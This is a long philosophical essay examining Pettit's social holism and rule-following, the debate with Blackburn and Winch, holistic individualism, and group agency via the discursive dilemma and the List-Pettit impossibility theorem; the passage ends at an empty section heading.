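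In *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, Pettit describes the atomist picture as one of "mental loners". On this picture, people can already think for themselves when they reach out to other minds, even if company in childhood triggered the ability.

### What depends on what?

Some versions of social holism are too obvious to be worth defending. In *Defining and Defending Social Holism* (1998), Pettit looked for a version that might be true without being trivial, which required several choices.

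Pettit chose to ask whether the capacity to think depends on other people because atomists suppose a person could have that capacity alone. They accept that some other properties depend on other people. No atomist denies that a woman of average height would stop being average if everyone else grew ten centimetres, or thinks that someone could be an aunt or a Prime Minister alone.

By thinking, Pettit means more than having beliefs. *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* (Pettit 2023) describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors for food. Pettit would say that the pigeon believes a door is triangular, and he would say the same of a simple robot that performed as well. But the pigeon cannot ask itself whether the door is really triangular and look again to get the answer right. Pettit holds that thinking involves this kind of effort. Social holism therefore allows that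 a solitary animal has beliefs.

The capacity to think also differs from the content of particular thoughts. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh has that belief partly because of how other people use the word "arthritis". An atomist can accept this, since a man with no community might have had different thoughts but would still have had some.

The answer also depends on whether the dependence is causal or constitutive. Everyone agrees that children depend causally on company to learn to talk, just as they depend on food to grow, but in principle something else, such as a brain operation, could have produced the same result. Social holism is about constitutive dependence, where one thing is part of what another consists in. A man's being married may depend causally on the friend who introduced him to his wife, but it depends constitutively on his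 wife, since nobody can be married without a spouse.

Pettit claims that thinking depends on interacting with other people, for instance by agreeing with, disagreeing with and correcting them. This is stronger than claiming that thinking depends only on other people's existence. Being average in height depends on others in that weaker way, because a woman can be average in height without ever meeting the people who make her so.

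Finally, the dependence might hold in every possible world or only in the actual one, and Pettit claims only that it holds in the actual world. He uses antibodies and immunity to explain how constitutive dependence can be contingent, even though it may sound necessary. An injection causes a woman to have antibodies against measles. Her immunity consists in having those antibodies in her blood, and is not a further state that they cause. But immunity is having something in the body that stops the disease, and under a different biology something other than antibodies might have stopped it. Similarly, interaction could be part of what makes human beings able to think even if other possible creatures could think without it.

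The comparison also suggests what a counterexample to Pettit's social holism would look like. Some people resist HIV without antibodies to it because they inherited cells that the most common strains of the virus cannot enter. So resistance to HIV does not always depend on antibodies, even in the actual world. If an actual human being could think without ever having interacted with anyone, social holism would need a similar exception.

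These choices affect what kind of evidence could support the thesis. It would not be enough to find that children who grow up without company never learn to reason, because atomists expect that too. Reflection on the concept of thought is not enough either if the thesis is only contingently true. Pettit compares social holism with physicalism, which philosophers defend partly by argument and partly from scientific findings. Social holism likewise rests on an argument about what thinking requires and on empirical assumptions about how human beings meet that requirement.

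### Learning the word "regular"

Pettit's argument starts from a problem about rules that he found in Wittgenstein and in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. A rule in this sense settles which answer is right in an indefinite number of cases. For example, one rule settles which shapes are regular, and someone who asks herself whether a window is regular is trying to conform to it.

Sometimes we follow a rule by applying a definition. A geometry student can call a polygon regular if all its sides are equal and all its angles are equal. But she then has to recognize equality, and if she defines that too, she has to apply the words in the new definition. At some point she must apply a word without a definition, and Pettit calls the rule she follows in doing so basic. Most people probably treat the rule for "regular" as basic when they apply the word to windows and hedges.

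Suppose a teacher explains the word by pointing to an equilateral triangle, a square and a regular hexagon. All three are regular, but they also all have fewer than seven sides, and one can cover a floor with copies of any of them without leaving gaps. A regular octagon has neither of these further properties, so the examples do not settle whether "regular" applies to it. If there are twenty more shapes to classify, there are

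2²⁰ = 1,048,576

ways of sorting them into regular and irregular, and all of them are consistent with the three examples.

After a few examples, a pupil is disposed to call the octagon regular and a jagged stone irregular, without considering the many other rules that fit the examples. Her disposition selects one of these rules, but Kripke objected that it determines only what she will say, whereas a rule determines what she should say.

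Pettit distinguishes the problem about rules from one that Jerry Fodor raised about representation. If someone takes a fight to be a game, why is this a mistake about games, rather than evidence that the person was representing games-or-fights all along? That question arises even for a pigeon or a robot. The problem about rules is how the right answer can guide someone who wants to get it right. A theory could answer Fodor's question without explaining this.

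In Pettit's solution, the pupil's disposition is distinct from the rule, but she uses it to pick the rule out. The disposition makes the triangle, the square and the hexagon look to her like examples of the same thing. She can then intend to apply "regular" to whatever has the property they exemplify for her. She does not have to describe the disposition or the rule to do this.

But this is still not enough if the property is just whatever her disposition leads her to call regular. She could then never be wrong, so she would not be trying to get anything right. Peter Winch made a similar point in 1958, writing that the notion of following a rule is inseparable from that of making a mistake. So the pupil needs a way to treat her own responses as misleading.

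Other people give a thinker a way to discover that she has misjudged something. Suppose she calls a window regular and her friend disagrees. They usually assume that they are talking about the same property and that one of them has misjudged it, rather than that they mean different things by the word. They look for something that could have interfered, and perhaps find that she was standing at an angle to the window. The property she is trying to track is the one that shows up when nothing interferes, and she and her friend discover what interferes by comparing their responses.

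If Pettit is right, her friends help cause her ability to follow the rule, and their practice of correcting one another is also part of what makes some of her responses mistakes. That practice is therefore part of what makes her a follower of the rule.

### Does the majority decide what is true?

Pettit expects people who disagree to find out what most others would say, and expects those in the minority usually to give way. A majority cannot make an answer true, though this account could suggest that it does. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, points out that if his whole community suddenly began to say that 57 + 68 = 5, he would still be correct to say 125.

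Pettit's account can agree with this, since people defer to the majority because they want to track the property and not just to fit in. The majority's opinion is evidence about who has misjudged the case. Suppose that eleven people look at a window and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it, independently of the others. The chance that most of them are wrong is

∑ₖ₌₆¹¹ (11 choose k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0003.

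The majority would therefore be wrong about three times in 10,000. But this calculation holds only if the errors are independent. If all eleven people stand at the same bad angle, their agreement proves very little. Pettit thinks majorities are bound to be right only where usage is a matter of convention, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box.

### Crusoe and the brain in a vat

Social holism requires a thinker to interact with other people at some time, but not at every moment. Robinson Crusoe, who seems to think perfectly well during his years alone on the island, meets this requirement because he grew up in society. When he judges that a plank is regular, he is still trying to track the property that he and his neighbours at home called "regular". If a ship's carpenter landed and disagreed with him, Crusoe would look at the plank again.

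Crusoe's neighbours may be more than a past cause of his ability to follow rules. Some constitutive dependence is on the past, as when a bill counts as a dollar because of who printed it, and Crusoe's ability could depend on his history in the same way.

The consequence is harder to accept for a perfect copy of Crusoe. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact duplicate of him, and he concluded that the duplicate would have no thoughts, at least at first. If lightning produced a duplicate of Crusoe on the next island, the duplicate would sort planks as Crusoe does and listen to the carpenter just as readily, although he had never met anyone. If the duplicate can think, then Crusoe's present dispositions seem to be enough for thinking, and his upbringing only caused them. If the duplicate can't think, we have to deny thought to a man who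 builds a hut and plans his winter stores.

A brain in a vat raises a similar problem. Suppose scientists have always fed it signals that simulate a life among other people. In the simulation, it argues with friends about windows and changes its mind when they persuade it. Pettit treated this case as a limit on his claim in a note to the 1998 paper. His claim is about how actual human beings manage to think, so it need not rule out thought in such a brain.

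However, the restriction to the actual world helps less here than with immunity. Someone immune under a different biology would have something in her body that we lack. Crusoe's duplicate has nothing that Crusoe lacks, so Crusoe also has whatever enables the duplicate to think. A holist who allows the duplicate to think therefore has to explain what Crusoe's real neighbours add. For a holist who believes the dependence is constitutive, it seems more consistent to deny that the duplicate can think, as Davidson did, although that is a less plausible judgement about the case.

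### Could one person follow a rule alone?

A person who has lived alone since infancy would be a better counterexample than Defoe's Crusoe. Blackburn uses Michael Dummett's example of such a "born Crusoe", who finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. He can solve it whenever he wants, perhaps using diagrams he has drawn, so he is not turning the sides at random. It is natural to say that he follows rules.

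Kripke's answer was that when we say Crusoe follows a rule, we are taking him into our community and applying our own criteria to him. Blackburn replies that we use our own criteria whenever we describe anything, including a tree on the island. The tree would be there whatever we thought, and Crusoe would be following a rule whatever we thought, too.

Blackburn wrote before Pettit had published his argument, and was criticizing the solution that Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks how a person knows that they used to mean addition by "plus", rather than a function that gives 5 for 57 and 68, two numbers they have never added. Blackburn calls this a "bent" rule. A bent rule for "regular" might exclude all polygons with more than a million sides. Nothing that one person or even a whole community has said so far rules it out, since communities have also classified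 only finitely many shapes.

This objection threatens Pettit less, because he relies on dispositions and not only on what people have actually said, and Blackburn partly supports him. Kripke argued that our dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too large for us to add. Blackburn answers that a glass's brittleness covers infinitely many places where it could break, including a rock at Alpha Centauri that it would never survive long enough to reach. A person's dispositions may likewise determine how to classify a polygon with a million sides, if they determine what she would say after repeating her usual procedures often enough. Blackburn agrees with Kripke, though, that dispositions cannot explain what being faithful to a rule consists in. And if dispositions help to select a rule, they do so for one person as well as for many.

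The dispute between them is therefore mainly about error. Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive stages of one person's life. If neighbours can treat each other as trying to follow the same rule, a woman can treat her earlier self in the same way. She might call a window regular on Monday, disagree on Tuesday, and discover on Wednesday that glare had misled her on Monday. He notes that even a calculator can be disposed to withdraw answers and substitute others.

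A sceptic could ask why her later response should count as a correction and not just a change. Blackburn answers that her judgements can belong to a project in which success matters. His example is someone who classifies private sensations to predict when they will recur, and finds that "System soon enforces recognition of fallibility." The same could happen with shapes. A woman who has always lived alone might pick out regular stones to pave her floor, find that the ones she chooses at dusk keep leaving gaps, and learn to check them in the morning. She would have discovered, without anyone else correcting her, that her judgement at dusk is unreliable.

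Other people would still be useful to her. If her errors were independent, looking on eleven different days would be as good as having eleven observers, but one person's errors often are not independent. If she is colour-blind, she will probably confuse the same two colours every day, while most of her neighbours would not. A community can also share a bias. Nearly everyone misjudges the lengths of the lines in certain optical illusions, and we find this out with a ruler, which a solitary person could use too. Other people make mistakes easier to detect, but this does not show that a solitary person could not make them.

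### Pettit's reply

Pettit concedes much of this. In a note citing Blackburn, he says an individual could conceivably notice variations in her own responses, identify what was obstructing them, and try to track the property that shows up without the obstruction. But he thinks this is "hardly robustly likely", meaning that it would take a lot of luck. He adds that the property she tracked might be idiosyncratic.

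He compares this with the case of imaginary "humanoids", who resemble us but do not yet follow rules. At first they respond to patterns as the pigeon does. They also hunt and gather together, so they come to pay attention to kinds of animals and plants and to name them. Suppose they use "tigroo" for one kind of animal, and two of them disagree about whether a tigroo is present. At this stage they might just walk away, since neither has any reason to think someone has made a mistake.

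According to Pettit, teaching changes this. A humanoid who teaches another to recognize tigroos assumes that there is one kind of animal that both can learn to recognize. If they then disagree, they will suspect that one of them has a poor view or poor eyesight. This gives them a standard they can fail to meet, so they count as following a rule. Research on real humans gives the story some support. Michael Tomasello found that children between one and three already commit to joint goals, such as building a tower together, and Kim Sterelny has argued that our ancestors were teaching skills to apprentices a few hundred thousand years ago.

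This is a plausible account of how people came to follow rules, but by itself it suggests only causal dependence. An atomist can accept that teaching made rule-following likely and still say that a lucky individual could have acquired the same ability. Pettit also needs to claim that interaction is part of what our rule-following consists in. His best evidence is that we normally aim at properties we take to be there for everyone. If the woman with the stones met people who disagreed with her, she could decide that her word meant something else, but we more often assume that somebody is wrong.

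But the more Pettit relies on our properties being shared, the closer he comes to a claim that atomists can accept, since tracking a property in common with other people naturally requires other people. To make this a thesis about thinking as such, he has to show that the woman's private property is not enough for thought. His concession makes that difficult, because she asks whether a stone is regular, tries to get the answer right and knows that she may fail, which is almost exactly what he requires of a thinker. The defensible claim seems to be that human beings in fact think in a social way, and that thinking alone is possible but would probably be rare.

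### Is the argument circular?

Pettit reports Miller's 2018 objection that Pettit's account may presuppose the rule-following it tries to explain. Teaching seems an especially doubtful starting point, because a pupil who hears "No, that isn't a tigroo" has to take it as a correction, and apparently must already understand that there is a right way to use the word.

Pettit replies that the humanoids only have to behave as if they assumed that there is a common pattern and that a disagreement needs explaining. They need not begin with any such thought. A pupil might look again after hearing "no" simply because she is disposed to. Once enough of these dispositions are in place, they amount to following a rule, much as David Lewis thought people could arrive at a convention about which side of the road to drive on without first having the idea of a convention.

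This answers the objection for teaching, but it is less convincing for joint action. Before any teaching takes place, the humanoids already have beliefs about kinds as such, for example that the others want to hunt this sort of animal. The pigeon lacks such beliefs, and many philosophers would say that a creature which has them can already think. Pettit can reply that the humanoids do not yet try to get their classifications right, which he requires for thinking. But then the ability to consider kinds and properties appears before mutual correction, so the argument from error cannot show that this ability depends on other people. Pettit derives it from joint action instead, and an atomist could ask whether creatures could plan a hunt together without already being able to consider kinds of animal.

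## Can one be an individualist and a social holist at once?

Pettit holds that people need one another to think and that no social law overrides their thinking. The publisher's description of *The common mind* calls this combination "holistic individualism". The phrase sounds contradictory because many writers treat individualism and holism as opposites. Pettit instead opposes individualism to collectivism and social holism to atomism, so four combinations are possible.

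### The four combinations

The table describes a park committee of each kind.

| | Atomism | Social holism |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Each member could have been able to think without ever meeting anyone. The members vote for their own reasons. Likely holder: Hobbes. | The members can think only because they have interacted with other people. They vote for their own reasons. Holder: Pettit. |
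| Collectivism | Each member could have been able to think without ever meeting anyone. But after a riot, a social law makes them close the park whatever they want. No clear holder. | The members can think only because they have interacted with other people. But after a riot, a social law makes them close the park whatever they want. Doubtful holder: Peter Winch. |

Hobbes seems to belong in the first cell. *Methodological individualism reconsidered* quotes his proposal to consider men as if they had sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and "without all kind of engagement to each other". "Engagement" here means obligation, so Hobbes is not quite saying that such men could think. But he goes on to discuss the agreements they might make, which they could hardly make without thinking. *Holism and Individualism in History and Social Science* notes that he was in effect a methodological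 individualist and yet favoured something close to absolute government. His politics do not count against placing him in the first cell, because subjects who obey a sovereign out of fear of punishment are still acting on their own beliefs and desires.

The collectivist row covers only what *Individualism versus Collectivism* (2015) calls hard collectivism, the view that social laws undermine our picture of ourselves as autonomous agents. Soft collectivism is the weaker view that human agency is less central than common sense suggests, and individualists can accept it. The row also excludes people like Maurice Mandelbaum, who defended social explanations but did not believe in impersonal powers.

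It is hard to find anyone who combined collectivism with atomism. Buckle might have held both views. He thought that a certain number of people must kill themselves each year, but that claim leaves open whether a person could think alone.

Collectivism and social holism are compatible only if social laws don't override everything a person says and does. According to the holist, people can think because they correct one another, and correction requires that a person who hears "no, that window isn't regular" can look again and change her mind. If a social law fixed all her answers whatever anyone told her, nobody could correct her, so on the holist's account she could not think. A social law could still make her vote to close the park.

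### Why Pettit's combination is consistent

Social holism is about what people need in order to be able to think, while individualism is about what happens when they use that ability. A committee member who argues for keeping the park open needs words that the other members understand. She can share a language with them and still disagree, and she needs that shared language to tell them so.

The interaction Pettit has in mind also leaves ordinary psychology intact. When a friend disputes a person's judgement about a window, she looks again because she wants to get it right. So individualism and social holism can both be true, as they would be in a town where people learned to think by correcting one another and then voted as they saw fit.

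Paprzycka agrees that the two questions are independent, and her claim that people sometimes act on someone else's desire doesn't connect them. In one of her examples, a crew member carries out an order during a rescue in a fraction of a second. Someone who had developed the ability to think without other people could later join the crew and obey just as quickly, so the example is no evidence for social holism. There is also no social law that makes the crew member obey.

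### Pettit on Winch

Winch's *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) denied atomism and then denied individualism, as if that followed. In his 2000 essay, Pettit separates three claims Winch made about understanding individuals from three about society. He accepts all the claims about understanding individuals but doubts most of those about society.

The first claim about individuals is that we cannot understand what people do without knowing the rules they follow. The second claim is that people follow some rules without being able to state them. Winch illustrated this with Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts p and "if p then q" but wants a further premise before he will conclude q. Whatever premise we add, he will want another, so at some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without a further premise. The third claim is that understanding people requires taking part in their practices,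 at least in imagination. Winch remarked that a man could know how often each Chinese word occurs without knowing that Chinese is a language. Similarly, a sociologist of religion has to learn from believers what counts as prayer.

These claims leave open whether social laws override psychology. So does the first of Winch's claims about society, that people depend non-causally on one another for the ability to follow rules. Pettit accepts that claim as a truth about human beings, although he thinks Winch argued for it badly. One of Winch's arguments was that social relations exist only through people's ideas, and that ideas are internally related, roughly in the way that nobody could understand "red" without understanding "not yellow". He concluded that social relations must be internal as well, and so part of what makes people who they are. Pettit answers that all of one person's ideas might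 be connected in this way even if she were the only person who existed.

Winch then announced that his view conflicts, "of course", with Popper's methodological individualism. Popper wanted to analyse social phenomena in terms of individuals and their attitudes, expectations and relations. Winch replied that the actions of individual persons cannot explain the meaning of the concepts this requires. Pettit finds two ways to read the reply:

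- If Winch meant that nobody could have developed these concepts in isolation, then on his own account the same is true of every concept. It gives no special reason to think that social facts are independent of facts about individuals.
- If he meant that the concepts also describe how people are related and how they think of one another, Popper could agree, because his list includes relations and attitudes.

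Pettit's examples show the gap in the argument. We can explain rising inflation by saying that people are charging more for their goods and why they are doing so, and secularization by saying that people are putting less energy into religious practice. Neither explanation depends on whether these people could have thought alone.

Pettit may be a little hard on Winch. Popper's thesis, as Winch quoted it, was about how to analyse or explain social phenomena, and someone can reject it without believing that social laws override anyone's reasons. Since Pettit found no argument for collectivism in Winch's book, Winch may have been a social holist who also rejected explanatory individualism. In that case, no one clearly holds the position in the last cell of the table either. The inference would still be bad, since social holists can also use the explanation of inflation.

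Finally, Winch claimed that sociologists discover general laws much as logicians discover rules of reasoning, by spelling out what people's concepts already imply. Pettit objects that reflection could then prove, for example, that more unemployment leads to more crime. This objection is decisive, because American crime fell after 2008 as unemployment rose, and nobody could have learned that by studying the meanings of the words. In the preface to the 1990 edition of his book, Winch admitted that its final chapter contained "serious distortions" and that he had made social relations seem too cosy by comparing them to a conversation.

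### One word for both questions

Suppose a journalist uses "holism" both for the view that thinking depends on other people and for the view that social forces override individuals. She writes that the committee's members can think only because other people correct them, so holism is true. She then writes that holism means society controls its members, and concludes that nobody could have persuaded the committee to keep the park open.

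Her evidence supports social holism, but her conclusion requires collectivism. The evidence even counts against her conclusion, because if the members change their minds when others correct them, the neighbours might well have persuaded them by showing that the noise came from the pub.

The word "collectivism" can mislead readers in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some authors use it for the view that social science needs social explanations. Barnes (2009) uses it in *Partial Wholes* for the view that people are in their essence bound to others, and contrasts this with the individualist's picture of people as atoms. But Barnes's collectivists may also regard their actions as largely self-determined, so in Pettit's terms they could be both social holists and individualists. Barnes's use of the word is legitimate, but a reader who assumed Pettit's sense would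 think that these people had given up their autonomy.

In *Holistic Arguments for Individualism*, Hennig argues from a holistic premise for another kind of individualism, on which only individual persons, and not groups as such, can take on moral responsibility. Pettit's holistic individualism does not imply this conclusion about groups.

### Is this what "atomism" usually means?

Little doubts that Jackson and Pettit use "atomism" as most people do. In *Atomism versus holism in social ontology*, he says atomists usually believe that everyone shares a core of pre-social psychological traits, such as self-interest, concern for survival and an ability to calculate risks. An atomist in this sense tries to describe individuals completely before working out how they will interact.

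Little also finds it unclear what Jackson and Pettit meant in 1992 when they said that thinking depends "logically" on other people. He suggests that atomism would be false if our basic traits included an impulse towards reciprocity, because reciprocity implies social relationships. But he points out that "logical" dependence might instead concern the meaning of the words we use to describe a trait, and that one could also ask what causes the trait.

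In his 1998 paper, Pettit clears up much of this by asking whether the capacity to think depends constitutively on interaction. If that is the question, reciprocity need not refute atomism. A woman who had always lived alone might be disposed to repay a favour if anyone ever did her one, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. We have to mention other people to describe her disposition, but she could have it without them.

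Little is right that "atomism" has a more common meaning than Pettit's. Economists who model people as purely selfish are atomists in the usual sense, but they can accept that people learned to think from one another and still depend on one another to do it. They can therefore be social holists in Pettit's sense without changing their models. A critic who thinks people are less selfish than economists assume will thus get little help from Pettit's argument about rules.

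Little's position, which he calls methodological localism, is close to Pettit's. He thinks that other people and institutions shape individuals from the start, but that individuals still act on their own understanding of their situation. But he goes further than Jackson and Pettit in believing that social structures have causal powers of their own.

### Is the base already social?

The most serious objection to holistic individualism is that the individual facts it uses to account for the social world seem to be partly social themselves. Ontological individualists say that facts about individuals, including what they think, fix the social facts. But if thinking itself depends on social interaction, then facts about what people think have social content.

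Winch illustrates the worry with a voter. To vote in a parliamentary election, a man has to live in a country with a parliament and understand how his vote bears on which government takes office. If we explain the government by saying how he and others voted, we have already mentioned the parliament.

The best reply is that the base can include interactions without including institutions. People could correct one another's judgements about stones or animals long before anyone had a parliament or a committee. Pettit says of a similar view he finds in Winch that a rule-follower needs relations with other people, but not any particular relations or any particular people. A member of the park committee may have learned to think from her parents, decades before the town set up the committee. So we can explain the committee by what its members and other people think, without assuming that the committee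 already exists.

We can treat the voter similarly. He marks a piece of paper, expects officials to count it, and expects most people to obey whoever gets the most marks. The term "official" would need the same treatment, and a full description would be very long. But this is the problem of presupposition that Kincaid raised for every individualist, and it would arise even if each voter could have thought alone.

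This reply completely protects Pettit's vertical individualism, which never required a base without social content. It also protects Currie's thesis fairly well, provided that correcting someone counts as a relation between individuals. Hodgson's objection that relations are already social structure applies to individualists whether or not they are social holists.

But the reply does not save the more ambitious project of explaining all social life in terms of individuals who could think before social life existed. Hobbes's mushroom men could not have agreed to set up a government if they could not yet think. A holist can explain parliaments and committees by what people say to one another, but has to take some conversation for granted. The philosopher John Searle regarded language as the most basic institution because other institutions presuppose it, but not the reverse. If he is right,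 the holist's base already includes one institution.

Pettit's story of the humanoids could remove this last institution from the base, because in the story both thinking and shared language come from simpler interactions. But, as argued in the previous section, the humanoids may already need some ability to think in order to plan a hunt.

The reply would fail if people depended on particular institutions for their capacity to think. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *social ontology collective intentionality and group agents* describes a "relational individualism" that allows social norms and roles to be partly constitutive of individual actors. If being chair of a committee were part of what made a woman able to think, the facts about her thinking would include a fact about the committee, and we could not use them to explain the committee without circularity. But social holism does not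 imply such dependence. A woman can resign as chair and think as well as before, and Pettit accordingly contrasts being a rule-follower, which nobody can easily give up, with being a judge or a politician.

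## Can a group be an agent if individualism is true?

Pettit's holistic individualism is about what people need in order to think and whether anything overrides their thinking. It leaves open whether the park committee is itself an agent, with beliefs and goals of its own. In 2014 Pettit treated this as a third question, separate from the vertical and horizontal ones. Singularism is the view that only individuals are agents. A singularist can still say that the committee wants quiet streets, but only as shorthand for something about its members.

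Pettit rejects singularism, but he sets a strict test for group agency. In his view, a group is not an agent in its own right if it takes each attitude mechanically from its members' attitudes on that issue. Suppose that on every issue a committee believes whatever most of its members believe and wants whatever most of them want. Anyone who knows where the members stand on an issue then knows where the committee stands, so Pettit agrees with the singularist that talk of this committee's mind adds nothing.

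People can also act together without forming a group agent. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and achieve it, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church has procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change, much as a simple robot that sets bottles upright can adjust to a bottle's size and position. To pursue goals flexibly, a group needs beliefs about its circumstances, and those beliefs should not contradict one another.

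### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a town appoints a panel of three to advise on closing the park at night. The panel agrees to recommend closure if and only if the noise is serious (p), it comes from the park (q), and locking the gates would stop it (r). Member A rejects p, B rejects q, and C rejects r, but each accepts the other two premises.

| | p | q | r | p and q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
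| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. Two of the three members accept each premise, yet nobody accepts the conclusion that follows from the premises. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, and *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) presents it as a generalization of the "doctrinal paradox", which legal theorists had found in courts. For example, two of three judges may hold that there was a valid contract, and two may hold that the defendant broke its terms, although only one judge holds both.

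The dilemma would be fairly rare if members' opinions were random. Each member can accept or reject p, q and r in 2³ = 8 ways, so the panel has 8³ = 512 possible profiles of opinion. Majorities accept all three premises in 4³ = 64 of them, and in 22 of those 64 a majority also accepts the conclusion. In the other 42, about 8% of all profiles, majorities accept every premise but reject the conclusion.

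The panel could avoid the problem by voting only on closure. But Pettit argues that any group with purposes will face the dilemma, and must then impose reason on the group as a whole and not just on each member. This seems too strong for a group that meets once, but more plausible for a panel that sits for years. Such a panel may have announced in March that the noise is serious and in May that it comes from the park, long before anybody suggested locking the gates. If it ignores these announcements whenever most members dislike the consequences, residents cannot rely on what it tells them, and it cannot use its own earlier conclusions to plan.

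### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and some other rule would do better. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet the following four conditions, which Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, quotes from their later book *Group Agency* (2011):

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of opinions that the members might have, provided that each member's opinions are consistent and complete. (Opinions are complete if they accept or reject every proposition on the agenda.)
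- **Collective rationality:** the group's own judgements are always consistent and complete.
- **Anonymity:** all members' opinions have equal weight, so if two members exchanged opinions, the group's judgements would stay the same.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' opinions on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem concerns agendas whose propositions are logically connected. We can see why it holds by imagining a committee of five that considers p, q and "p and q". Two members accept both p and q, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and one accepts neither. Three members accept p, three accept q, and three accept that p and q are not both true. Anonymity means that only these numbers can matter, and systematicity means that equal numbers must have the same effect. So the committee must accept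 all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to hold that p is false, that q is false, and that both are true.

We can construct a similar profile for any larger odd number of members. With an even number, a tie on p is enough, because p and its negation then have equal support.

A group that wants to be consistent must give up one of the conditions. It could give up completeness by requiring larger majorities. With k propositions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. The panel votes on four propositions, so it would need a majority of more than three quarters, and all three members would have to agree. It would then reject closure and have no opinion about the noise, its source or the gates.

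Giving up universal domain would help if the members could always be lined up from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. But each panel member is alone in rejecting one of the premises, so each would have to stand at an end of the line, and a line has only two ends. List and Pettit see no good reason to expect such alignment even after discussion. If the group gave up anonymity and let the chair decide everything, it would be consistent, but it would have only the chair's opinions.

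List and Pettit therefore prefer to give up systematicity. For example, the panel could vote on the premises and accept whatever follows from them. Under this premise-based procedure, the panel recommends closure even though no member thinks the facts justify it. Although this may be a poor way to run a park, the panel's recommendation follows from its stated reasons, as a reasonable person's would.

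### Set-wise supervenience

Now suppose that all three members reject p and accept q and r. They again reject the conclusion unanimously, but the premise-based panel gives a different answer.

| | Votes for p | Votes for q | Votes for r | Votes for the conclusion | Panel's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member rejects a different premise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Close the park |
| All three reject only p | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Keep it open |

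The panel's judgement on closure is a function of what its members think about all the premises, since the panel accepts closure exactly when at least two members accept each premise. It is not a function of what they think about closure, because their votes on closure are the same in both cases. List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, say that the supervenience must be "setwise" and not "proposition-wise", meaning that the group's judgement on one proposition depends on the members' judgements across many propositions.

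This is how List and Pettit reconcile group agency with individualism. The panel passes Pettit's test because its view on closure does not follow mechanically from its members' views on closure. Yet it could not have reached a different view unless something about its members had been different.

In this example, the panel can accept a conclusion that all three members reject, but only in a few profiles. All three members reject the conclusion in 7³ = 343 of the 512 profiles, and the panel accepts it in only six of these, one for each way of distributing the three rejected premises among the three members. Someone who predicted that the panel would reject the conclusion whenever all its members did would usually be right.

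As with the park committee's majority rule, the supervenience base has to include the procedure, because two panels with identical opinions can reach different judgements if they follow different procedures. With the votes in the first table, a conclusion-based panel would reject closure and then have to drop at least one premise. Another procedure adopts whichever consistent set of judgements is closest to the members' own. Accepting all four propositions would produce six disagreements with the members, because each of them rejects one premise and the conclusion. Adopting A's, B's or C's opinions would produce only four. This procedure therefore also rejects closure, but it leaves a three-way tie over which premise to drop. An individualist can accept that the base includes the procedure, since which procedure a panel follows is a matter of what its members and the people who set it up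 do and accept.

### The straw-vote procedure

A premise-based rule settles in advance which judgement the group will give up, so the members never have to consider whether to revise a premise instead. Pettit favours a straw-vote procedure, which leaves the choice open. Members vote on a proposition and compare the result with the group's earlier judgements. If these conflict, the members consider the revisions that would make the group consistent again and vote on which to make. The panel could withdraw its acceptance of p, q or r, or it could accept closure after all.

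Flanagan (2017) points out in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* that the second vote may be inconclusive. Suppose that each member would most like to drop the premise he or she rejects. A would prefer to drop p, then q, then r; B would prefer q, then r, then p; and C would prefer r, then p, then q. Two members would then rather drop p than q, two q than r, and two r than p. The panel needs some further arrangement, such as a fixed order of voting, to reach a decision.

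With this procedure, the group's judgements no longer supervene on the members' initial opinions. Two panels could begin with the votes in the first table and drop different premises, but only if one panel's members then argued or voted differently from the other's. The result therefore still supervenes on what the members do over the whole process, and no group mind has to intervene between the two votes.

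### Are group agents indispensable?

A singularist might accept all this and say that the panel is just a device for combining opinions. But List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we have a provisional justification for assuming that certain organized groups really are agents. The first premise is that we cannot make sense of these groups' behaviour without ascribing agency to them. The second is that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.

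List supports the first premise by mentioning that economists treat firms as rational agents, and that theorists of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. He thinks a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does. The second premise relies on the same reasoning about groups that leads us to accept gravity and electromagnetic fields. The justification is provisional because our best theories may turn out to be wrong.

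The argument does not imply that every collection of people is an agent. Ascribing a goal to the pedestrians in a street as a group would explain nothing more about them. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, because in those cases the individuals remain the agents. But a firm whose directors disagree bitterly can still be an agent, as long as we need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

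The first premise is the weaker one. Treating firms as agents is obviously useful, but that does not make it indispensable. Someone who knew the panel's votes and its procedure could predict its recommendation exactly without ascribing any belief to it. List could reply that someone who knew enough about a person's neurons might predict her vote without mentioning her beliefs, and nobody concludes that she has none. That is a good reply for large organizations, whose workings nobody can follow in such detail, but it is less convincing for a panel of three, because we can easily do without mentioning the panel's beliefs.

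### Strategic voting

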